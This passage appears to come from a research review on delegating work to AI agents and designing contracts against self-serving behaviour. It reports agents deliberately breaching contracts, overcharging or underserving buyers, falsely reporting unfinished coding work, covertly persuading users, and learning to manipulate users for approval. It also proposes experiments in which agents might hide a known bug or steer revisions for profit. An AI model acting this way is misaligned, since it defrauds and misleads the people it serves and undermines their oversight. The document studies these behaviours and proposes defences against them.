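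Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol each played against a program that keeps to the contract until its opponent breaks it. The agents broke the contract in 16 to 90 percent of games, depending on the model and its role. GPT-5.6 Sol broke it in 90 percent of games as the customer, typically by withholding the last payment after receiving all the meals. Agents playing the supplier, whose position is closer to a contractor's, broke fewer contracts.

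| Supplier | Games in which it broke the contract | Average profit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.7% | 53.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 28.9% | 54.7 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 16.1% | 40.7 |
| Program that tries to comply | 2.8% | 49.0 |

Two of the three models thus earned about a tenth more than the program that tried to comply. The agents broke easy contracts about as often as difficult ones, so difficulty does not explain the breaches. A preliminary analysis of the agents' reasoning classed 93.6 percent of the customers' breaches as deliberate, but only 55.6 percent of the suppliers'. In one game, a Claude Opus 5 supplier stopped delivering once the remaining payments no longer covered the cost of its ingredients. A human caterer might have asked for a higher price at that point. ContractSim cannot show whether an agent would make such a request honestly.

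Sajja and colleagues prompted the agents only to maximize their own payoff. When they added an instruction not to break the contract first, or a statement that the agents would deal with the same partner again, the rate fell to between 2.8 and 13.1 percent. Profits fell too, and suppliers that received both additions earned much less than the compliant program. A supplier can therefore prevent most breaches by adding a sentence or two to the prompt, but it has a financial reason to leave them out.

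The agents also wrote incomplete contracts. They reached a deal in 159 of 162 negotiations, but they did not include clauses on what should happen after a shortfall unless told to. In one of the most unpredictable settings, only three of nine model pairings agreed on contracts that made both sides better off. The clauses that agents added when told to did little to make the contracts more complete or easier to fulfill.

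### Selling repairs that the buyer cannot judge

Two studies used language models to rerun the student experiment on credence goods. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* used Claude 3.5 Sonnet in one-round markets. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) used GPT-5.1 in one-round and 16-round markets. Both studies kept the values and costs of the original experiment.

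Each seller received either no objective or one of three objectives: to maximize its own payoff, to care only about fairness toward the buyer, or to maximize the combined payoff of buyer and seller. The table shows how often sellers delivered the small repair for a serious problem in the 16-round markets, where buyers could choose among four sellers.

| Seller | Neither protection | Neither, but buyers recognize sellers | Verifiability | Verifiability, and buyers recognize sellers |
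|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 73% | 64% | 53% | 36% |
| GPT-5.1, no objective | 100% | 87% | 100% | 99% |
| GPT-5.1, own payoff | 100% | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1, fairness | 2% | 5% | 0% | 2% |
| GPT-5.1, total payoff | 6% | 3% | 3% | 13% |

Students became more honest when buyers could check the repair or recognize the seller. GPT-5.1's honesty depended almost entirely on the objective it was given. With none, it cheated nearly as much as when told to maximize its own payoff. A supplier's agent could therefore commit fraud without being told to. The prompts may have encouraged the cheating, though, since they told every agent to "find a strategy to play this game". An agent that believes it is advising a real customer might behave better.

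The AI buyers did little to discourage cheating. They looked mainly at whether prices were low and ignored which repair earned the seller more. In the markets where they could recognize sellers that were maximizing their own payoff, the four buyers together earned 55 over the 16 rounds, compared with the 102 they would have earned by staying out.

Verifiability raised the students' share of the possible gains from trade from 13 to 34 percent when they could not recognize sellers. But for GPT-5.1 with no objective, it cut that share from 47 to 9 percent.

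Both studies tested liability only in the one-round markets. Every buyer traded when there was liability, whichever model ran the market, while no buyer run by Claude 3.5 Sonnet traded without it. Even with liability, sellers that had no objective or were told to maximize their own payoff did the small repair where it was enough and charged for the large one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also did this in 92 percent of cases when told to maximize the total payoff, because overcharging moves money between the two sides without changing the total.

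Overtreatment, doing more work than the buyer needs, is the kind of cheating most like an unnecessary change order. Here it came mainly from GPT-5.1 sellers told to care about fairness, an instruction meant to protect buyers. Erlei and Meub explain that buyers gain more from a small repair than from a large one, so a seller can even out the payoffs by doing the larger job.

In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, people also bought from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was instructed to maximize the seller's payoff. With neither protection, 44 to 50 percent of people approached an AI seller, compared with 66 percent for a human one. In one version, the model first received data on 300 decisions from markets between people. With verifiability, it then charged 4 for the small repair and 8 for the large one, which gave it a profit of 2 on either. In theory, a seller that earns the same profit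 on both repairs has no reason to cheat. Sixty-seven percent of people approached the model, but it delivered the small repair every time, even to buyers with serious problems. This suggests that a price list that makes a human seller trustworthy may not make an AI agent trustworthy.

These experiments resemble steering more closely than the hold-up game does, because sellers profited from their own diagnoses. But buyers committed to a seller before the diagnosis and made no decisions afterwards. Sellers also chose between only two repairs and knew each buyer's problem for certain.

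### Changing the requirements during the work

Agents on real projects seldom have such perfect knowledge. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 records of people working with coding agents. In 56 percent of them, the first instruction left out something the project later turned out to need. Of the useful requirements people added afterwards, 52 percent could have been worked out from the project itself.

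Liu and colleagues then built 64 tasks in which the user does not know all the requirements but the agent could discover them. For example, customers' payments keep timing out, and the user asks the agent to add an automatic retry. An agent that reads the request logs can see that most of the timed-out payments went through and only the confirmation got lost, so a simple retry would charge those customers twice.

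Eight leading models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had success rates 53 to 67 percentage points lower on these tasks than on versions with complete instructions. In many failures, the agent never opened the record that mattered, or produced the relevant evidence but did not use it. These results cast doubt on the premise that agents notice flaws their principals miss. An agent cannot deliberately hide a flaw it has not found, so most undisclosed flaws in current work may be oversights.

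Besides finding out what is missing from a request, an agent has to handle requirements that arrive later. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 61 programming tasks whose requirements arrived in stages. Of the 147 groups of requirements that came after the first request, 85 depended on information the agent could not have had earlier, and 42 followed a direction that earlier requests had suggested.

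| How the user gave the requirements | Tasks completed, average of 12 models |
|---|---|
| All at the start | 40.3% |
| In stages | 51.6% |
| In stages, with reports of failures | 64.1% |

The best model, GPT-6 Astra, completed 72.1 percent of tasks in the last of these conditions. Agents did worst when they received a complete specification, but the comparison does not show that incomplete specifications are better, because agents that received requirements in stages also got several turns to work on the code.

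When a stage failed its tests, two rounds of correction made it fully correct only 15.4 percent of the time. Feng and colleagues also rechecked requirements that had worked earlier and found that later work had broken 11.4 percent of them.

*EVOCODE-BENCH* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 agents on 26 longer tasks with a total of 227 rounds, and stopped each attempt at its first failure. Even when only the best of four attempts counted, the pass rate fell from 46.7 percent in the first round to 21.3 percent in the fifth and 7.7 percent in the tenth. Agents passed 43.2 percent of the early rounds that extended the program, 31.9 percent of those that corrected an earlier requirement and 25 percent of those that contradicted one.

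The agents' own earlier code caused much of the decline. When Shen and colleagues replaced it with a correct version, the agents could solve 57 percent of the rounds they had failed. Poor early work can therefore make later revisions expensive, just as the payroll software's design made a rival's module costly to add. A provider that charges by the token would earn more from the extra work whether or not the agent planned it, so a large bill for revisions is weak evidence of planning.

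An agent can also affect later requests by misreporting its progress. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build other agents and let them practice on a few sample cases. The new agents that scored 90 or more out of 100 on the samples averaged 9.9 on cases their builders had not seen. Some builders also reported finishing work that their own records showed they had not done. A principal who believes such a report will not ask for the missing work. This effect resembles steering, but an agent that overrates its own work would also produce it.

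These coding tests measure how well agents cope with revisions. They can't show whether agents would exploit revisions, because no test makes one revision more profitable for the agent than another.

### Getting people to follow the advice

An agent that wanted a particular revision would still need the principal to agree. The best evidence from a commercial setting on whether an agent can win that agreement comes from *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). In two experiments, 2,012 people chose an e-book to receive, using either a search engine or a chatbot based on one of five leading models. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the catalog as sponsored.

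When people used the search engine, which placed sponsored books prominently, 22.4 percent chose one, little more than the 20 percent expected from random picking. When the chatbot tried to persuade people to choose a sponsored book, 61.2 percent did. Most people did not notice the promotion, and labeling the books "Sponsored" made no significant difference. When the chatbot was instructed to conceal its intent, fewer than 10 percent detected it.

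An agent can thus gain much of the real authority over someone else's decision. But choosing a free book is a minor decision, and most people probably had no strong preference. A manager who decides whether payroll must be accurate to the cent has more at stake and can ask colleagues. The researchers also told the chatbots what to promote, so the experiment tested how well the persuasion worked but not whether agents would attempt it unprompted.

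Users may have a simple defense, which is to ask for a table of the options. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) tested sponsored recommendations in 12 models and found that such a request, about thirty tokens long, removed the effect of sponsorship in all of them, though this defense did not apply to harmful sponsored products. A payroll manager could similarly ask for every possible revision side by side, with its cost, but that would help less if the agent left an option out. *TourMart* (2026) offers a method for auditing AI travel agents for a similar problem, steering customers toward bookings that pay a commission.

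The person who benefits from the advice can also work inside the principal's organization. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) examines whether a model's recommendations help the executive it reports to earn a bonus. In one trial, the chief executive's bonus required an operating income of $9.8 million, and the forecast was $30,000 short. The model's reasoning included the fact that ending a research program would save $75,000 that quarter, enough to reach the target. The case for ending the program also treated the $525,000 already spent on it as a sunk cost, which is a legitimate argument. This is similar to steering a specification revision, because the advice would change what the company does and the chief executive would benefit. But a single trial cannot show how often models do this.

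The largest persuasion studies of 2026 concern donations and politics. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues) found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla), a chatbot covertly argued against people's opinions on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single openly persuasive conversation.

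The results for books and politics differ a lot, perhaps because people already had opinions about the policy but not the books. If so, an agent would have the most influence over technical requirements the principal has never thought about, such as how a program should round overtime pay, though neither study tested this.

In all of these cases, someone arranged for the model to promote something or told it whose interests to serve. Training can also produce manipulation that nobody asked for. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams et al., 2024) trained language models on approval from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate and deceive those users to get better ratings. Even when only 2 percent of the users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating the others normally. The models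 were small by today's standards and the users were simulated, but an agent that learns from whether people accept its work would face a similar incentive.

### A direct test

Researchers could plant a flaw in a specification and vary how the agent is paid. Suppose a company wants a new payroll program that matches the old system's results to the cent. The old system has a bug that underpays night shifts by a few cents an hour, so a program that meets the specification would reproduce the error. The manager does not know about the bug, but the agent can find it in employee complaint records.

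The manager could revise the specification in three ways:

- Make an exception for night shifts and pay them correctly. This is cheap and solves the problem.
- Rebuild all the pay rules from scratch. This also solves the problem but takes ten times as much work.
- Require a match only to the nearest dollar. This makes the program easier to pass, and the manager may never learn about the underpayment.

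Each agent would receive the same project and one of four pay rules, chosen at random.

| Pay rule | What would earn the agent more |
|---|---|
| The same pay whatever happens | Nothing |
| Payment by the token | Recommending the full rebuild |
| Payment only if the manager accepts the program | Saying nothing about the bug, or recommending the looser match |
| A fixed fee, with later changes billed separately | Reporting the bug only after delivery |

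The researchers would record whether and when the agent disclosed the bug, and which revision it recommended. Agents on fixed pay would show how often honest advice favors each revision. If 20 percent of them recommend the rebuild and 30 percent of those paid by the token do, the extra 10 percentage points are due to steering. Detecting a difference of that size reliably would take about 290 runs under each pay rule, and more if many runs used the same project.

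Silence is harder to interpret, because the agent may not have found the bug. The logs would show whether it had opened the complaints. The researchers could also copy the conversation just before delivery and ask the copy directly about errors in the old system. Yao and colleagues used a similar method when they continued a buyer's conversation to see what it would offer for an adapted machine. If the agent then describes the bug it hadn't mentioned, it probably already knew about it, though the question might have prompted it to look at the evidence again.

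Another check is to reverse the incentive with a second set of projects, in which the exception for night shifts takes more work than the rebuild. An agent that recommends whichever revision uses more tokens is responding to the incentive, while one that still recommends the rebuild may just prefer clean code.

At first, the manager could be a program that accepts every recommendation, which would isolate the agent's behavior. A later version would need real managers, because a biased recommendation does no harm if they notice the bias and discount it. Some managers would receive only the agent's advice and others a full list of the options, to test whether the defense from *Just Ask for a Table* also works for specifications.

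Describing a pay rule in the prompt tests only whether the agent acts on an incentive it has been given. To test what an agent learns from training, researchers could train one copy of a model on whether simulated managers accepted its work and another on whether the work was correct. Both copies would then receive the payroll project with no mention of pay. If both found the bug equally often but the copy trained on acceptance disclosed it less often, the difference would have come from training.

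## Contract designs for tasks delegated to AI

A company that delegates work to an AI agent can change how it pays, who reviews the specification, how much a late revision costs and which terms the two sides settle beforehand. It can also look for an agent with suitable training. Research on these designs is mostly proofs, simulations and proposals, and several of the designs were meant to prevent poor work rather than self-serving revisions.

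Payment goes to the provider rather than the agent, and *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) points out that an incentive has no effect on an agent's behavior unless it enters the agent's own decision problem. A payment rule can still influence the agent through the provider, which chooses the model and writes its standing instructions. A training method shapes the model but leaves the provider's interests unchanged.

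### A migration with a flawed requirement

Suppose a company asks an agent to move its billing records into a new database, a job that will take several days. The specification requires prices with two decimal places. But some customers' prices include fractions of a cent, such as $0.0375 per text message, so rounding would make their invoices wrong. The acceptance tests compare prices only to the nearest cent, so they would pass despite the error. The agent notices the fractional prices on the first day, before it has converted anything.

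The company pays a fixed fee for the migration and twice the provider's cost for any change. If it accepts whatever the agent recommends, the agent has these choices:

| Agent's choice | Provider's cost | Cost to the company | Provider's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report the flaw now and recommend four decimal places | $100 | $200 | $100 |
| Report it after delivery, when the records need converting again | $700 | $1,400 | $700 |
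| Report it now and recommend a new pricing module | $1,500 | $3,000 | $1,500 |
| Say nothing | $0 | $5,000 in wrong invoices | $0 |

An agent serving its provider's profit recommends the module, which solves the problem at 15 times the necessary price. If the company would refuse the module, the agent earns its provider the most by waiting until after delivery.

### Paying for quality when the client can leave

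*Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) studies a provider that can secretly substitute a cheaper model. The client sees only whether each task passes and can leave at any time, as with subscriptions and pay-as-you-go services. Under these conditions, two common ways of paying for performance fail.

Suppose the client pays for each success and leaves after the first one. The provider receives a single payment whichever model it uses, so it prefers the model with the lowest average cost per success. In the leaderboard data that Velasevic and colleagues use, Claude Opus 4.1 passed 61 percent of coding tasks at $27.03 per attempt, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed 50 percent at $8.05. A success costs an average of $44.31 with Opus 4.1 (27.03 ÷ 0.61) and $16.10 with 3.7 Sonnet (8.05 ÷ 0.50).

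Suppose the client pays only if every task passes, and leaves at the first failure. The record always ends with a failure, so the client never pays, and the provider again has no reason to run the stronger model.

The solution is to judge the whole record when the client leaves. Let M be the probability of that record under the weaker model, divided by its probability under the stronger one. The client pays a fixed sum B if M is at most 1, and otherwise pays nothing. With the pass rates above, each pass multiplies M by 0.82 (0.50 ÷ 0.61) and each failure multiplies it by 1.28 (0.50 ÷ 0.39). M is 0.86 after two passes and a failure, so the client pays, but 1.05 after one pass and one failure, so the client pays nothing. Over a long record, the provider has to pass about 56 percent of the tasks to be paid.

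Velasevic and colleagues prove that, among rules that work however the client leaves, none has a lower maximum payment than this one. That maximum can still be high. If the client might leave after one task, then under their formula B must be at least the difference in cost divided by the difference in pass rates, which is 18.98 ÷ 0.11, or about $173 for a task that costs $27 to run. A provider that honestly uses the stronger model would still go unpaid 39 percent of the time. The client can accept more records as good enough, but B then has to rise further.

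These figures are calculations from leaderboard data, and no provider has worked under such a contract in a trial. The contract binds the provider, which chooses the model. Because the contract addresses quality, the provider in the migration example might choose a model more likely to notice the fractional prices, but the contract would not pay anyone to report them.

The payment rule could even reward steering. If the agent persuades the company to relax its tests until the weaker model passes 70 percent of them, the provider can switch to that model and still exceed the 56 percent threshold. The company would have to recalculate the rule after every revision.

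*Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (Yılmaz, Villin and colleagues, 2026) designs pay for cases where the principal knows the truth and the agent is mistaken, the reverse of the migration problem.

### Inspecting only part of the work

Paying to check quality can leave the client with no gain from delegating a task. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* gives an example in which a provider can use a free model whose answer is worthless, or spend 1 on a model whose answer is worth 2. The client can tell the answers apart only through an inspection that costs 1. To get the good answer, the client pays 1 for the inspection and 1 to the provider, which together equal the answer's value.

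Under an adaptive contract, the client checks a cheap signal first and pays for a full inspection only after certain results. The researchers calculated the best such contract from data on three OpenAI models answering 805 prompts. The cheap signal was whether an answer exceeded 250 characters. In the full inspection, people compared the answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo. The client valued an answer that won this comparison at $2.

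Under the best contract, the client inspects only the short answers and pays $0.47 for each one that wins. The client pays $0.03 for each long answer without inspecting it. The client gains an average of $1.00 per answer, 14 percent more than under the best contract without selective inspection. Length is informative because the cheapest model tended to write longer answers than the most expensive one. A real provider could presumably learn the rule and shorten the cheapest model's answers.

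In a second calculation, which used coding tasks, the client could run two tests and then decide whether to run eight more. When testing was cheap, the client did best to run the additional tests if the first two had passed. At a higher price, it did best to run them only if the first two had failed, and at a still higher price, not to run them at all.

Adaptive contracts also bind the provider and address quality. But when a requirement is flawed, the choice of inspection could matter. In the migration, the cheap signal could be the acceptance tests, and the inspection could be an engineer recalculating a sample of old invoices from the new data. That would expose the rounded prices, because the engineer would check what the company needs instead of what it specified. A provider that expected to lose its fee over wrong invoices would have a reason to report the flaw early. It would also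 bear the risk of the company's mistake, and would probably charge for it.

### Paying other agents to review the specification

Herweg and Schmidt proposed paying a bidder who reports a flaw as much as the bidder could have earned by keeping quiet. With AI agents, the company can more cheaply separate reviewing the specification from doing the work. Several agents review the specification and a sample of the data, and an agent from a different provider does the migration. The reviewers cannot sell the correction, so they gain nothing by keeping quiet about a flaw or by recommending the pricing module. Their reward therefore only has to be large enough to make looking for flaws worthwhile.

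Suppose a review costs $20 and each of two reviewers has a 50 percent chance of finding the flaw. As in the original design, the company pays a reviewer only if the other one did not report the same flaw. The reward that covers the cost of looking depends on how much the reviewers' findings overlap:

| If one reviewer finds the flaw, chance that the other does too | Chance that at least one finds it | Chance that a given reviewer is the only one | Reward needed |
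|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (independent) | 75% | 25% | $80 |
| 90% | 55% | 5% | $400 |
| 100% (identical) | 50% | 0% | No amount is enough |

Copies of one model probably belong near the bottom of this table because they share blind spots, although different instructions and random variation in their answers would reduce the overlap somewhat. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) similarly warns that a lack of diversity among agents makes their failures more correlated. A company could measure the overlap by planting known flaws in old specifications and counting how often two copies find the same ones.

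Copies also make collusion easy. Two rival firms would have to negotiate who reports which flaw, but a provider that runs ten copies can have one of them report each flaw and collect the reward every time. The company should treat all the copies from one provider as a single reporter. It should also avoid reviewers from the provider that will do the migration, since that provider still earns $1,500 from the module if the review finds nothing.

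Nobody appears to have tested this adaptation. The reward applies to the reviewers' provider, and a method in *Resist and Update* (2026) could complement it by acting on the model itself. The method runs the model once with the incentive neutralized, then adjusts the internal signals behind its answer, confidence and caveats toward their values in that run, while the model can still respond to evidence. This worked in three families of models, but a faster version that needs only one run lost part of the effect. The method might stop a reviewer from playing down a flaw under pressure, but it would not make the reviewer search harder. A review at the start also cannot catch a problem that emerges only during the work.

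### Making late changes cheaper

Waiting pays in the migration because a correction costs $700 after delivery instead of $100. How far a company can reduce that difference depends on what the agent has already done. Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort an agent's actions into four classes:

| Class | Effect | Example in the migration |
|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | Changes nothing outside the agent | Reading the old records |
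| Reversible | The agent can undo it exactly | Creating a table in the new database |
| Compensable | The agent can make up for it at some cost | Sending a customer a wrong invoice |
| Irreversible | Nothing can make up for it | Deleting the old prices without a backup |

When a revision arrives, Zhai and colleagues' method finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with it. The agent returns to the point just before that action, undoes or compensates for everything done since, and continues from there. They prove that this minimizes the cost of undoing and discarding work, if that cost grows the further back the agent goes. Better planning cannot help once the agent has taken an irreversible action that conflicts with the revision.

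They tested the method with the model DeepSeek-V3 on three simulated tasks, such as arranging a trip. It scored 3.07 out of 5 for quality, compared with 3.17 for starting over, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. It discarded 0.78 completed steps per run, while starting over discarded 11.41, or 14.6 times as many. But it used about 137,000 tokens per run, including those used for scoring, compared with about 117,000 for starting over. If the work were priced per token, the method might therefore have cost more than starting over.

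An agent also has to know which parts of its work belong to which version of the requirements. *GITHARNESS* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) saves each version together with the state of the work at that point, much as programmers save versions of their code. After a change, a separate agent works out the full current requirements and picks a compatible earlier state to continue from. In one set of tests where requirements changed over seven turns, this produced correct database queries in 80 percent of cases, compared with 66 percent for restarting after every change and 69 percent for carrying on as usual. On coding tasks, which are the closest to a migration, the method achieved 62 percent, restarting 61 percent and carrying on 56 percent.

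The company could record with each version of the specification who proposed the change and what the agent had told that person beforehand. It should keep this log where the agent cannot edit it. But if the manager proposed a change after reading a misleading progress report, the log would still list the manager as the change's author.

If better records and reversible steps cut the late correction from $700 to $150, waiting earns the provider $150, only $50 more than reporting the flaw at once. This weakens lock-in whether the model or the provider would have exploited it. But the module still earns $1,500, and a manager who knows that changes are easy to undo may approve them with less care. Because the agent usually decides the order of the steps, the company should require it to delete old records and send invoices last, after a person has looked at some results.

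### Fixing terms before the work starts

Under what Tomašev and colleagues call "contract-first decomposition", a principal delegates a piece of work only if someone can verify the result precisely, and otherwise splits it further. In the migration, the company would have to write a test for a correct invoice. It would then have to decide whether a recalculated bill must equal the old one, which could expose the flaw before work began.

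The agreement would also cover monitoring, compensation for cancellation, and renegotiation after unforeseen outside events. It could name a backup agent to take over at an agreed price if the first one misses a checkpoint, which would leave less room for hold-up. These terms bind the provider that accepts them. The framework is a proposal without experiments, and it does not settle who should write the tests, which matters because an agent that writes its own can make them easy.

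A price list could remove the extra profit from the expensive fix. The company might pay the cost of any approved change, plus a flat $100 if the agent reports the flaw before conversion starts. The provider would then earn the same $100 whether the fix is four decimal places or the module, and would gain nothing by waiting. Equal margins should in theory lead a seller to act honestly, but they failed to do so with an AI seller in one of the credence-goods experiments, so a company should not rely on them alone. A flat payment per change also encourages the agent to report trivial flaws.

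Terms like these still need someone to enforce them. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes a way to make contract terms impossible to break. The parties write their contract in a formal language, and the agent works inside a sealed system called the Airlock. Before each action, the agent must supply a mathematical proof that the contract's clauses will still hold, and the Airlock runs the action only if a small program accepts the proof.

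In their example, a family hires a travel agency's agent with a budget of 2,000 euros and a rule that hotels must be rated at least 7 out of 10. The agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, but the Airlock rejects the booking because the hotel has no rating yet. An AI model that both sides chose in advance then rates the hotel 5, and asking again returns the same recorded rating. The agent can't make the booking, whatever its motives, because no valid proof exists.

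The guarantee therefore binds both the model and the provider if the Airlock is secure and the contract describes the outside services accurately. Ciliberto and colleagues have proved the guarantee and checked the proofs by computer. They have not yet tested whether agents can find the required proofs quickly and cheaply enough on real tasks.

Enforcement cannot correct a contract that requires the wrong thing. Ciliberto and colleagues mention a travel contract that requires a flight and a hotel but not matching dates. In the migration, if a clause required two decimal places, the Airlock would stop the agent from storing the correct prices. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest using another agent to search for outcomes that satisfy the clauses but that the parties would not want. That agent might show the company a text message billed at $0.04 instead of $0.0375.

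A clause that limits spending on changes could be more useful than one that fixes the format. A $500 cap would rule out the $3,000 module and the $1,400 late correction but still allow the $200 fix.

A ban on all revisions would go further than the cap. In the hold-up experiment, an option that ruled out renegotiation protected the AI sellers' investments. But a ban costs the company $5,000 if the specification has a flaw, which averages $1,000 when the chance of a flaw is 20 percent. Under the cap, the company spends at most $500 on changes, necessary or not, so the cap is cheaper whenever the chance of a flaw exceeds 10 percent. This assumes that the necessary correction fits under the cap; if it costs more, the cap blocks it, as a ban would.

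### Training an agent to gain nothing from changing the requirement

Some parts of the world, such as a person's preferences, are hard to write a good reward for and easy to manipulate. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call these parts "delicate" and train agents not to use them as a means to an end. A principal's requirement would be a natural candidate for the same treatment.

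In a simple example, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 and the short path earns 10, but a person is blocking the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. A path-specific objective calculates the agent's score as if the person were still standing there, so pushing gains nothing and the agent takes the long path. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short path.

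Let a be the agent's action and Z(a) the requirement that results from it. Ordinary training rewards U(a, Z(a)). The path-specific version rewards

U(a, Z(ā)),

where ā is a default action, such as saying nothing about the requirement. In the earlier payroll example, the agent's expected reward would stay at 0.40 even if it talked the manager into relaxing the accuracy test, because its score would still depend on the original test.

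Farquhar and colleagues also tried the method on a simulated news recommender. Ordinary training gradually changed the users' tastes, and three versions of the method slowed the change without a meaningful loss of accuracy. But an agent can influence people even when it has no incentive to do so. The simulated users always grew fonder of what they saw, so their tastes drifted even when the recommendations were random. The method also requires an estimate of what would have happened under the default action. Over several steps, developers cannot get that estimate from experiments alone and would have to rely on simulations or further assumptions.

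A more serious objection is that the rule can also discourage good advice. If the default is silence, an agent that reports the fractional prices receives the same score as if the company had never heard of them, so it gets no reward for a task that takes some effort. *Constructive Alignment* acknowledges a similar problem with baselines in which the AI does not intervene, which help to limit manipulation but are inadequate when people's existing preferences are harmful. A related trade-off appears across the eight notions of alignment that Carroll and colleagues compare.

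Developers could instead make honest disclosure the default by basing the agent's score on the requirement the company would have adopted after a full report. Rounding the prices and saying nothing would then score badly. But someone would have to decide what a full report contains and predict how the company would respond. According to *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026), current frameworks do not reliably separate helpful support from legitimate persuasion or manipulation. Alternatively, developers could reward a verified flaw report separately and give the agent no credit for which revision the company chooses. Neither variant has been tried on specification revisions.

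*MONA* (2025) offers a different compromise. The agent learns from the immediate reward for each step plus an overseer's estimate of how much that step will help later. If the agent exaggerates the migration's difficulty on Monday, it gains nothing in training when the company accepts easier work on Friday. The agent can still earn credit on Monday for reporting a real flaw. The weakness is that the overseer may believe the exaggeration and approve of it.

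All these methods constrain only the model. A provider that profits from changes has little reason to use them, and it can still instruct a well-trained agent to sell modules. The company usually cannot inspect the training.

### The migration under each design

The table shows the provider's profit from each way of correcting the flaw, again assuming that the agent serves its provider and the company accepts the agent's recommendation. If the agent says nothing, the provider's profit is zero in every row.

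| Design | Correct now | Correct after delivery | New module | Agent's best choice | Binds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes at twice their cost | $100 | $700 | $1,500 | Recommend the module | Neither |
| Anytime or adaptive pay, with the same tests | $100 | $700 | $1,500 | Recommend the module | Provider |
| Separate reviewers, if they find the flaw | $0 | $0 | $0 | Migrate to the corrected specification | Provider |
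| Cheaper late changes | $100 | $150 | $1,500 | Recommend the module | Both, but only against lock-in |
| Flat $100 for early reports | $100 | $0 | $100 | Report now, with no preference between fixes | Provider |
| Enforced cap of $500 on changes | $100 | Blocked | Blocked | Report now and recommend four decimal places | Both |
| Enforced ban on revisions | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Say nothing | Both |
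| Path-specific training, with silence as the default | No gain in score | No gain in score | No gain in score | No preference, and silence takes least effort | Model |

Paying more for quality or making late changes cheaper leaves the module as the provider's best choice, because neither affects the profit on unnecessary work. Making late changes cheaper matters more if the company is alert enough to refuse the module, because delay is then the provider's next best option.

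The reviewers and the cap complement each other. Two independent reviewers would both miss this flaw a quarter of the time. In those cases, the cap would still make reporting the flaw early the working agent's most profitable choice. The cap would also cover flaws that appear only after the work begins. To set it, the company needs a rough estimate of what ordinary corrections cost, which it could get from the version histories of earlier migrations.
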